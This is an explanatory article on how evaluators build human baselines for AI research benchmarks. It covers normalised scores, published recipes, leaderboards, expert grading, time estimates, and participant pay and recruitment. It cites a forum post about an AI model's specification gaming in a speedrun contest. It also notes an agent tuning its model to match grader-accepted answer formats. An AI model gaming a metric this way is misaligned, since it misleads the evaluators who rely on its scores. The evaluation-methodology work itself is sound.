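# Human and hybrid human-AI baselines in evaluations of AI research ability

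## What human baselines are and what they are used to show

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people perform an evaluation's tasks, which evaluators compare with an AI system's score. In evaluations of AI research ability, they usually make this comparison to estimate how much of the work of building AI systems could be done by AI. Raw scores are not enough to judge this, because few readers know what a good score on a research task looks like.

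Take a simple case. An expert in training language models and an AI system each get one day and one GPU, the kind of chip on which such models train. Both start from the same small language model and have the same job: to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The starting recipe gives a loss of 3.60. By the end of the day the expert has it down to 3.30 and the AI system to 3.24. (The numbers are invented, but real evaluations come close to this set-up.)

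The two numbers show that the AI system beat the expert in this comparison, but it is unclear what else they show. The expert may have slept for eight of the 24 hours while the AI system ran experiments. A second expert might have reached 3.20, and the order might have reversed over a week. The expert may have had access to an AI assistant throughout, or the rules may have forbidden one. Even if the result held up despite all of these concerns, lowering a loss that somebody else chose is only one part of a researcher's job.

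### Agents, budgets and reference points

The AI system in the example is an agent, meaning a model with tools and a surrounding program (the scaffold) that lets it act over many steps. The scaffold runs the model's commands on a computer and feeds the results back, so an agent's score belongs to the model and scaffold together. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models do the work of an applied scientist, who questions a (simulated) business customer, builds an agent for that customer and tests it. When instructed to improve its work against a test set of its own, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Anthropic's coding scaffold and 44.7% in the researchers' scaffold. Without that instruction the order reversed, with 51.7% in Anthropic's scaffold and 55.7% in the researchers'. The two scaffolds did not run under the same limits, so the gap is hard to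 attribute, but the model's name alone clearly does not identify the system tested. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating the whole system for roughly this reason, but concede that the ability credited to a model then depends on its scaffold.

A budget is the limit on an attempt, set in elapsed time, working time, computing time, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) or money. Several limits often apply at once. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had to balance their use of tokens, external computing and time. Both runs used less than half of the money allowed for model calls, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Because an attempt may not use its whole budget, a report should also give what each side used.

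An effort curve plots the score reached against the time or money spent, for humans or for an agent. The agents in *ResearchGym* (2026) made most of their gains early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, says that agents commonly do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones, though it expects this pattern to stop holding at some point. Where the pattern holds, allowing one day rather than one month can change whether agents or people score higher.

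A human baseline can be a reference solution, which is an existing human solution, such as a published method or one that the task's author wrote, whose score the agent has to reach. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) uses the published training recipe of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, which the researchers ran on the same hardware. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 reached a lower perplexity (a measure that falls as loss falls) with about half the training compute. This result shows that the agent improved on the recipe, but not that it outperformed the recipe's designers, who never attempted the task. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, plausibly contributed to the gain. METR notes that Muon was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, so an expert starting today could also have used it.

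A paired human baseline deals with this problem. People make fresh attempts at the same tasks the agent gets, under conditions matched as closely as practicable. A baseline is unaided if the rules bar people from using AI systems, and hybrid if people and AI produce the reference point together under a stated division of labour. The baseline in *AppSci-Bench* is both paired and hybrid. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Anthropic's coding assistant with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent also ran on Opus 4.8, but in a different scaffold and with three hours to build. *AppSci-Bench* therefore compares Opus 4.8 alone with Opus 4.8 used by an applied scientist, and does not include applied scientists working without AI.

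### The normalised score

Research tasks come in different units: loss on one, seconds of running time on another, accuracy on a third. To put them on one scale, evaluators often compute a normalised score, which sets a stated weak solution at 0 and a stated human reference at 1:

normalised score = (score − weak solution) / (human reference − weak solution)

In the example, the weak solution is the starting recipe, which scores 3.60, and the human reference is the expert's score of 3.30. The agent's 3.24 becomes (3.24 − 3.60) / (3.30 − 3.60) = −0.36 / −0.30 = 1.2. The minus signs cancel, so the formula also works for measures where lower is better.

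The agent improved on the starting recipe by 1.2 times as much as the expert did. This does not show that the agent is a 20% better researcher, because the last few hundredths of a loss usually take far more effort than the first few. The score also depends on both anchors, the starting recipe and the expert's result. With the agent's loss fixed at 3.24, its score would rise to 3.6 if the expert had stopped at 3.50, or to 1.6 if the evaluator had chosen a stronger starting recipe with a loss of 3.40 and kept the original expert result. When the human reference barely improves on the weak solution, the denominator approaches zero and the score becomes nearly meaningless, so it helps to print the raw values of both anchors beside any normalised score.

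### Four claims a baseline may support

In educational testing, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this view to AI evaluation, where it implies that stronger claims need more evidence. People use human baselines to support at least four claims: that a task is feasible for people, that it has a certain difficulty, that an agent matches an expert under stated limits, and that an agent could replace research labour. The results of Srivastava and colleagues, which include scores from 0 to 1 and difficulty ratings from the human participants, help to distinguish these claims.

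| Task | Two human attempts | Agent, mean of three builds | Difficulty (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice review | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Records of customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Slide decks | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Questions on a customer database | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 | 5 |

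Showing that a task is feasible takes the least evidence. One person who succeeds under the task's rules is enough, as is a working reference solution, though a larger sample is more reassuring. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that 82% of expert attempts scored above zero within eight hours. On invoice review, both people came close to a perfect score, so the agent's 0.72 is a genuine shortfall. On bank customer service, neither person scored above 0.21, so the agent's 0.09 could reflect a weak agent, a time limit that is too short for anyone, or a fault in the task. Two failures do not prove the task impossible, either.

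A claim about difficulty needs several attempts, by people whose skill the report describes, and a measure that means the same thing across tasks, usually working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled people to estimate how long each of 170 tasks takes someone who knows the field but not the specific problem. Such times can be used to compute an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In a note on the limits of this method, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for the human times could shift the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. The people METR timed were skilled professionals, and top engineers would have been faster. The estimates left out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.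 This is defensible, but if some people gave up because a task was long, leaving out their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. Epoch AI, a research institute, suspects that the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly and quit early.

Asking participants to rate a task's difficulty is cheaper than measuring their scores, but it gives an evaluator less information. In the table, five tasks have difficulty ratings ranging from 2.5 to 4, but their average human scores are all between 0.54 and 0.62.

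To claim that an agent matches an expert, an evaluator needs a described group of people, attempts by the agent under the same limits, and enough attempts on each side to tell a difference from luck. Srivastava and colleagues compare their agent with two people per task, which is a small sample. On the task using records of customer calls, the agent's mean falls between the two human scores, which are 0.29 apart, so whether the agent is ahead depends on which person it is compared with. Across the seven tasks, the agent beats the average human score on three and the better human score on one. The agent's means also include only successful builds. The study is careful to treat each human attempt as a point of comparison, not as a gold standard, and concludes that neither side is consistently ahead.

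A claim that an AI "matches an expert" is incomplete unless it specifies which experts, what tools they had and how long they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any important differences between the human and AI tests. None of these items is specific to biology, and the list would work just as well for research evaluations.

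A paired baseline alone cannot show that an agent could replace research labour, which is a much larger claim, partly because the tasks leave out some of what research involves. METR points out that many parts of AI research and development do not consist of maximising an existing number, and Epoch AI argues that real tasks come in bundles and depend on context that closed benchmark tasks do not require. Similar final scores can also hide differences in the work. In *AppSci-Bench*, the human participants drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, while the best model drew out 65%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, conclude that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. They propose comparing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If the mixed teams do better than AI alone,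 people are still adding something. They acknowledge that such an experiment would share many of the weaknesses of the tasks it uses.

Combining studies does not automatically close the gap. Suppose one study finds that an agent matches experts at lowering a small model's loss in a day, and another finds that researchers at some company spend a third of their time lowering losses. These findings do not show that the agent could take over a third of the researchers' work, because those researchers train large models, alongside colleagues, in code they have known for years, and nobody has tested the agent there. Reynolds argues that two well-supported steps make a supported chain only if the second step starts from what the first establishes, or if someone supplies evidence connecting them. Neither condition holds here, so an evaluator who wants to claim that the agent could replace that work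 would have to sample tasks from the actual work, include the parts without a ready-made score, and check that the results hold up in the workplace.

### Why research tasks are harder to baseline than exam questions

Exam-like tests have a fairly standard method for setting a human baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large sample of adults the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and then calculating the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. This works when a question takes minutes, has an answer that a marker can check, needs no special equipment and can be attempted by most educated adults, but research tasks usually meet none of these conditions.

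The tasks take too long for evaluators to collect large human samples. According to METR, most benchmarks of AI research and development report either no human baseline or only a human score at eight or 40 hours. A person also cannot repeat a task without remembering the first attempt, whereas an evaluator can restart an agent with no memory of earlier attempts as often as the budget allows.

Unlike an exam mark, which has a maximum, an open-ended score such as a model's loss can keep improving for as long as someone works on it. A human score on such a task is therefore meaningful only for a given working time, and evaluators who want to know how the comparison changes with effort have to record scores along the way. Small gains can also be noise. When METR ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, two older models appeared to make progress, but repeated runs of their final programs showed no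 improvement over the starting point.

Finding that out takes more computing time, which is also expensive. In most of METR's runs, experiments made up around 70–90% of the total cost. A fair human attempt requires access to the same machines, which cost money even while the expert is thinking.

Expert baselines are expensive because few people can do frontier research well and their pay is high. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) puts the average cost of an expert's run at $9,123, including computing. Estimating a 99th percentile takes at least about 100 people, which at that price would cost more than $900,000 for a single task. Chan and colleagues add that human performance is less reproducible than an AI system's and that participants differ in skill, which makes results from different years hard to compare. In practice, evaluators settle for a handful of people or a published solution,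 so the result depends heavily on which they pick.

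## Choosing the human reference point

An evaluator can use an existing human reference, such as a published method or a competition leaderboard, or obtain a new one. A new reference can be a judgement from the researchers who first worked on the question, an estimate of how long a person would need, or fresh attempts by experts. These options differ in price, but they differ more in how much is known about the human effort behind them.

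| Reference point | Cost to the evaluator | Human effort behind it | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method or author's solution | Computing time to rerun it | Often months, rarely on record | The task is feasible |
| Competition leaderboard | Very little | Many entrants, unknown hours | The task is feasible; rough difficulty |
| Original researchers as judges | Days of expert time per project | Months on the same question | The task is feasible, given months |
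| Estimated working time | Very little | None beyond the estimate | Rough difficulty |
| Fresh paired attempts | Often thousands of dollars per attempt | Known, because the evaluator records it | Feasibility, difficulty, and a match with experts under stated limits |

None of the five options can establish on its own that an agent could replace research labour, so the last column omits that claim. Expert judgement of a whole project probably comes closest, since it covers more of what researchers do.

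### Published methods and authors' solutions

A published result is a cheap human reference point because the research has already been paid for. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan turn such results into tasks. They delete a paper's own method from its code and keep the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper used for comparison. The agent has to devise a method that beats the older ones, and the paper's result is the target. To check that the remaining code still worked, the researchers put the deleted method back and got scores close to the published ones. They also restricted the agent's web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers, to keep the agent from looking up the deleted method.

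An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted five tasks, with three runs per task. Each run had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 for model calls. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest older method, and it did so on only one of its task's two measures. The task was about explaining a model's predictions for time series. The run scored 0.589 on the first measure, above the paper's 0.463, but 0.525 on the second, below both the paper's 0.602 and the older method's 0.573. Current agents may do much better, but the design is still useful, and so is the warning against declaring a win on one of two measures.

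Garikaparthi and colleagues summarise performance by dividing the agent's score by the paper's score, which can make a failed attempt look almost successful. On a task about teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.42% accuracy and the paper's method 88.01%, so the agent appears to have achieved 91% of the paper's result. But the older method in the agent's starting files reached 86.75%, so the agent did worse than the code it started with. If that method is set at 0 and the paper's result at 1, the agent's normalised score is (80.42 − 86.75) / (88.01 − 86.75), or about −5.0. This score exaggerates the shortfall, because the paper's method improved on the older one by only 1.26 points.

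The bigger problem is that published results are selected successes. *ResearchGym* started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out for talks or other distinctions, cut these to 90 by automated screening, and then picked five by hand. Each target is therefore a method that worked, particularly pleased reviewers and runs on modest hardware. The pool excludes papers that failed, and authors seldom report how many ideas they abandoned.

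Suppose 20 research groups attack the same problem, and their gains over the older method follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The best group will gain about 1.9 points on average, and that group publishes. An agent that gains one point has done better than about 84% of such groups but has achieved only about half of the published improvement. The published group may also have worked for months, while the agent had 12 hours. Falling short of the paper is therefore weak evidence that the agent is worse than a typical researcher with 12 hours.

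When a benchmark deletes a paper's method, evaluators can easily test whether an agent falls short even when given the idea. The *ResearchGym* team gave the agent a short description of the paper's central idea, without code or settings. On the task about new categories, the agent built a faithful variant but reached only 78.52%, below the older method. At least part of its shortfall on that task therefore came from difficulty carrying out the idea.

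Published solutions can also be too easy to beat. *Singularity-Bench* uses recipes and software that engineers built for real use as its references, and reruns them on the same hardware as the agent's work. The agent starts from a minimal codebase, has no internet access and gets 4 to 12 hours. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent.

| Task | Human-built reference | Reference score | Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
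|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 |
| Prepare a model for a fixed later round of training (accuracy) | PRISM data mixture | 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 |
| Train a coding agent by trial and error (share of tasks solved) | Miles recipe | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.99 |
| Serve a large model (simulated income in dollars per GPU-hour) | SGLang | 8.18 | 11.52 | 1.41 |
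| Build a coding scaffold (mean task score) | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 |
| Run 28 models on one cluster (service score) | Dynamo with KAI Scheduler | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 |

The six ratios average 1.25. The other ten agents average 0.60, partly because a failed task counts as zero and six of the 11 agents failed to build a working server for the large model.

More than half of Opus 5.5's margin over 1 comes from the second task. The later round of training in that task mostly teaches the model how to format its answers. Opus 5.5 had already trained its model to answer in the formats that the graders accept, although it could not see the test questions. PRISM uses 52.5% of its tokens for raw web and code text, and its designers were not working towards this score. The margin on the coding scaffold is also fragile, because Opus 5.5's scaffold fixed just one more bug than Claude Code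 did. Each fix is worth 1/15 of the score, or about 0.067, and the whole lead is 0.030, so Opus 5.5 would have lost with one fix fewer.

The paper treats a match with one of these references as evidence that an agent could substitute for a human-built solution at that layer of AI development. This seems fair if "solution" means the software. A match is much weaker evidence that the agent could substitute for the people who wrote SGLang, because they had to serve many models and many kinds of user, while the agent had to serve one model to one kind of traffic.

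Using a published recipe as the reference still takes work and compute, because the evaluator has to run it. For its first task, *Singularity-Bench* trained two published models under the time limit and kept the better one. This is good practice, because a badly chosen recipe would have made every agent look better than it was. *Singularity-Bench* also had to adapt the Miles recipe from eight GPUs to four of a newer type. Its full set of results took about 4,000 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, an early-stage project that also scores agents against published human recipes, lists sample tasks that need up to 20,864 GPU-hours per run.

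Cutting off the internet does not remove what a model learned in training, and most of these references are well known. Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by choosing a method that the models it tested had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation that tests whether agents can find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. An agent can match SDPO's improvement with a different technique. The best attempts by recent frontier models reached 15% of SDPO's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

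Agents can beat mature software yet get only 15% of the way to a new technique. These findings are compatible because an agent can beat an existing system by combining and tuning known techniques, whereas matching SDPO seems to require an idea the model does not already have. Evaluators who want to measure invention should therefore prefer a recent method the model has not seen to a famous one. However, Epoch AI's result so far rests on a single paper, and SDPO was itself selected because it succeeded. Nobody knows how far a human expert who had never heard of SDPO would get with the same GPU time.

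### Competition leaderboards

A leaderboard gives an evaluator a range of human results, while a paper gives only one. The best-known early benchmark to use leaderboards this way is MLE-bench (2024), which consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. A program scores the agent's entry by the competition's own measure and compares it with the human leaderboard. The evaluator doesn't have to pay people to attempt the tasks, and can say what share of entrants the agent would have beaten.

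Beating competition entrants is harder to interpret. Some entrants work for weeks and others submit once, and leaderboards generally rank both without recording their hours. An agent above the 90th percentile has outscored 90% of the people who chose to enter, which is a different population from experts who tried hard for a day.

Solutions to old competitions are also on the web, where models train on them. Garikaparthi and colleagues list MLE-bench among the benchmarks vulnerable to this problem. They also tested ML-Master, which had held the top result on MLE-bench, and it performed poorly on the *ResearchGym* tasks. This is consistent with the suspicion that leaderboard results overstate research ability, but doesn't prove it, because the team had to adapt ML-Master to a setting it was not built for.

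Using a contest that is still running avoids part of the problem, but the human reference keeps changing. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a tuned entry that needs 3,290 steps under the company's own checks. The latest record claim, not yet accepted, was 2,600 steps. An agent that needed 3,000 steps would have beaten the tuned entry but achieved only 42% of the reduction needed to match the claimed record. The agents also had information that a better method existed, which whoever first finds an improvement cannot have.

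The effort behind a record also varies widely. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Its authors say people have put some effort into the record but have not pushed it very hard. Claude Fable 5 started from the record solution, which takes 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on that, so the authors started them from an older solution that takes 2.59 seconds. Those two models could therefore improve on their starting point without setting a record, whereas any improvement by Fable 5 would be a new record.

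By April 2026, four recent contributions in the NanoGPT speedrun's public history were credited to AI agents. The top entry on a leaderboard may no longer be a human result, so evaluators should record the date of the entry they use and check who made it. The number of contributors and the time since the last improvement are also worth reporting, as rough signs of how hard people have tried.

### The original researchers as judges

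Comparing an agent's work with a paper or leaderboard requires a number, and much research does not produce one. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues developed shadow evaluations, in which an agent is given the central question of an unpublished paper but not the paper itself. The unpublished paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the findings are not yet public, the agent cannot look them up or recall them from training.

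The team ran this on two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data that doesn't fit its assumptions. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question (five plus a one-day extension), $3,000 for model calls, GPU credits and access to the open web. The reviewers gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They did like that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas, and that the agents had run hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering.

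The agents left almost two-thirds of their allowance unspent on the first question and 59% on the second, which weakens the explanation that the budget was too small. The original authors had spent far longer and used many more GPU-hours, but each agent faced only one question from a larger paper, and the authors helped to set the computing budgets. The extra day did not rescue either paper. A further run on the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and showed many of the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues believe that more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. That is plausible, though only a much longer run could confirm it.

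The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach. They were also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, they published the reviews and other records, and the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms. That agreement is weak evidence, because the agents' self-review never accepted a draft, and the team concedes that it may have been rejecting everything regardless of quality.

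The lack of a human comparison seems more serious than the lack of blinding. No person wrote a paper on either question in six days with $3,000, so nobody knows what such a paper would have scored. A good doctoral student might also have got a 2. The agents' scores fell short of the conference's standard, but this doesn't show that people would have done better under the same limits. An evaluator could fix this by commissioning a human paper under the agent's budget and having outside experts grade both papers without knowing which is which.

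The conference standard is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A score near the borderline would therefore mean little, but a 1 or a 2 is more reliable. More reviewers would help, but each review takes days from one of the few people who know the question well, which is why the study covers only two papers.

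### Estimated working time

The cheapest option is to estimate how long each task would take a person, without having anyone attempt it, and report how often agents succeed on tasks of a given estimated length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this method for research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

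These figures describe difficulty in units anyone can understand, and the tasks come from real work. They do not show that agents match researchers, because they include no human success rate. A researcher given four hours for a "four-hour" task will sometimes fail too.

Length also seems to explain only part of the difficulty. In October the two length groups were 11 percentage points apart, whereas OpenAI reports 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for serving models. The average can therefore change with the mix of tasks, even if the agents don't. If staff gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52%, and if three-quarters were monitoring, it would be 65.5%. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have changed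 which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If staff now hand over harder work, the average could also hide progress.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. An evaluator who uses estimated times has to decide whether such work counts as a success and whether to subtract the correction time from the hours saved.

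The effect of an error in the estimates depends on its pattern. If every estimate is twice the true time, the 46% applies to tasks of one to two hours, and agents can handle tasks only half as long as claimed. The growth rate is unaffected because the error is the same in March and October. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, they will reach any given length four months later than the estimates imply.

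Errors that grow with task length are more harmful because they distort the estimated doubling time. If agents progress from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks in eight months, the task length they can handle doubles every four months. But if the time estimates are right for the short tasks and twice the true length for the long ones, agents will appear to have progressed from one hour to eight, doubling every 2.7 months. Random errors put some short tasks in the long group and some long tasks in the short group. This narrows the gap between the two groups' success rates, so agents look less sensitive to task length than they are.

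The evidence is thinnest for long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of METR's task suite, METR measured human times for few of the tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest rely on estimates. Strong agents complete most short tasks, so their time horizons depend heavily on the long ones. An evaluator should at least mark which times are measured and say whose time the estimates refer to, because a change that takes three hours for someone who wrote the code could easily take a newcomer a day.

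### Fresh paired attempts

Only paired attempts let the evaluator set the limits for people and record what they did within them. They can therefore support the claim that an agent matches experts under stated conditions, which the cheaper options cannot. However, they may set the bar below what an expert would achieve in their own job, because participants usually have hours or days for a task they have not seen before, while a researcher at work draws on months of experience with the same code and question. A published method tends to have the opposite bias, setting the bar above what a typical expert would reach in a day.

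Paired attempts are expensive, but an evaluator does not need them on every task. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks, each with a published solution and an estimated working time. *TasteVal* reports a cost of $9,123 per expert run. At that rate, three attempts at every task would cost about $1.09 million, and three attempts at ten tasks about $274,000. If the evaluator picks the ten at random, their results also help to interpret the other 30. For example, if the experts need only 60% of the estimated time on average, the remaining estimates are probably too high as well. If the experts reach 0.4 of the published improvement within the limit, an agent's 0.5 elsewhere in the suite looks respectable, although it would look like a failure against the published solutions alone. Ten tasks give only a rough correction, and it will not hold for each task separately. Picking the ten easiest tasks to staff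 would make even that correction less reliable, since those are likely to be the shorter and more familiar ones.

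## Recruiting experts and running their attempts

If people in a paired baseline do badly for reasons unrelated to the task, such as boredom or an unfamiliar editor, the agent looks better than it should. If these problems slow people down, they also inflate the agent's time horizon, because the task counts as longer.

The main example is HCAST, a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that METR released in 2025. According to Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph*, 140 engineers made 563 attempts at its tasks, about four each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, used 97 of those tasks and kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, a 62% success rate. Including two other suites, the study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. In a reply to the forum post *Notes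 on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors put the cost of the human attempts at over $150,000, excluding infrastructure.

### Choosing and screening people

The evaluator first has to decide whom the baseline represents. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling demographically representative adults with at least an upper-secondary education, but few of them could train a language model, so research tasks need a narrower group. This could be skilled engineers who are new to the code, specialists in the task's area, or the people who maintain the code. METR chose the first group. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk on METR's research, compares them to skilled engineers in their first day or week in a job.

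METR found these people mainly through its staff's professional networks, and Witkin objects to its describing the results as times for "humans". He is right that the label is wrong, because a sample of professional contacts cannot support a claim about engineers in general, let alone everyone else. It can still give a useful estimate for skilled newcomers, provided the estimate is described that way. Most participants had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they were probably faster than the average engineer but probably slower than researchers at a leading AI company.

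The evaluator then has to check that recruits can do the work. METR's recruiting notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered applicants a paid sample task lasting 15 minutes to eight hours, and accepted people without formal credentials if they did it well. A work sample is better evidence than a CV, but only for the kind of work it samples. Witkin notes, from METR's own account, that HCAST participants sometimes received tasks that only loosely matched their expertise. A good web developer may need hours to learn what a GPU specialist already knows, and those hours make an agent look better by comparison. An evaluator can reduce this bias by testing people briefly in each area, with problems that are not in the evaluation.

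Letting experts choose their own tasks can bias the comparison in their favor. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, assigned people the papers they were most confident about replicating. This probably raised the human scores, and the agent had no such choice. Some matching is reasonable, because researchers rarely work on subjects they know nothing about. A fair compromise is to match experts to an area, assign tasks at random within it, and record any tasks they decline.

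### Pay and bonuses

Weak incentives lower human scores, because people stop trying when the work becomes tedious. The effect was small in *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer test questions with and without a chatbot. One pilot rewarded correct answers and another did not, and mean accuracy on mathematics was higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons. The participants came from an online panel and the researchers compared two separate pilots, so this is weak evidence about experts, who would also have far more time to lose interest during an eight-hour task.

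A badly designed reward can also distort the result. METR's notice offered $100 an hour plus two bonuses, both based on the average time participants took on the task. Everyone who succeeded would get $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest of them would get another $100 for each hour.

Suppose the average is four hours. Someone who succeeds in four hours without being the fastest earns $600, or $150 an hour. Someone who takes six hours earns $800 in total, but only $133 an hour. The fastest person, finishing in three hours, earns $900, or $300 an hour. Witkin argues that hourly pay inflated METR's times because slower work earned more money. His argument holds if the participant has no other task to do. If another task is waiting, participants lose money by working slowly or by persisting with a task that looks hopeless.

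METR's contractors seem to have been in the second position. Epoch AI suspected that they had an incentive to quit early, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, since contractors could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Early quitting therefore looks like a bigger problem in HCAST than deliberately slow work. METR also paid developers by the hour in a separate trial, and Becker saw nothing in the recordings that persuaded him they were working slowly on purpose. Neither observation rules out that some people who stayed to the end padded their hours.

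For open-ended tasks, the notice offered the larger bonus only to the top scorer. Someone who doubts they can win has little reason to keep improving their score. The model text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a better scheme, with hourly pay and bonuses that rise as a participant's score passes 60%, 70% and 80%. For a research task, the evaluator could set such thresholds between the starting score and the reference solution. Paying people for a minimum number of hours before they may drop a task also helps, because quitting early then earns them nothing.

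### Preparation, instructions and tools

People can spend much of the recorded time learning how a test works. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5–15 minutes, people often spent 25–75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Across the recordings, people spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. An agent doesn't have to relearn these things, so counting that time makes the agent look better.

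Whether to count the time people spend looking things up or learning the test environment depends on the claim being made. Someone hiring a contractor pays for the time spent looking things up, but not for learning METR's submission system. The evaluator can keep that learning out of the measured time by first giving people an untimed practice task in the same environment. METR did something similar for its shortest tasks, which take only seconds, by starting the clock after people had read the general instructions.

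Preparing participants in the task's subject changes whom the baseline represents. An engineer who spends two days reading about a training method before the clock starts is no longer a newcomer to it. Coaching from the task's author is worse, since a small hint can save hours and the agent never receives it. METR had a person complete every task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Its own staff made many of those attempts, and Kwa and colleagues rightly left them out of the baseline. If a participant asks about unclear instructions, the evaluator can answer in writing and add the same answer to the agent's instructions.

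HCAST participants worked in the same software environment as the agents. They could use the internet but not language models, and METR checked their screen and audio recordings for cheating. It threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. RE-Bench allowed these tools, which may have raised its human scores.

Giving people and agents identical conditions can make the comparison unfair. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that evaluators design most tests for models, so people may need a different interface. An expert who has used one editor for ten years will be slower in a bare command line, which gives the agent an advantage. It seems best to match the conditions that affect which solutions are possible, such as files, hardware, internet access and number of scoring attempts, but let people use their usual editor. The report should then mention this difference.

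### Recording the work and counting failures

The evaluator should record working time separately from elapsed time and decide in advance which one to compare. METR stopped the clock during breaks. The evaluator should also give each participant one identifier for the whole study. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts, of which 495 were correct. It lists 31 participation records, but its two recording systems had no identifier in common, so the results could come from 31 people or from a few who took part several times.

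*Think Fast* and METR both exclude failed attempts when computing how long tasks take, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. The bias in METR's times is probably worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. As a result, agents get too little credit for completing those tasks.

The forum post by the HCAST task contributor gives an example of how large this error could be. METR mostly stopped attempts at about eight hours. In the example, one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. Among people who finish within eight hours, the average is 4.5 hours on both tasks, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The success rates would differ, however, with about 78% of people finishing the first task in time and only 7% finishing the second.

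Publishing success rates beside the times is therefore an easy safeguard. Survival analysis goes further by treating a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. METR says this would lengthen its estimated task times. The method works well for people who run out of time, but less well for those who leave because they are bored or have better-paid work. The evaluator should ask everyone who stops why, and let interrupted people resume where possible.

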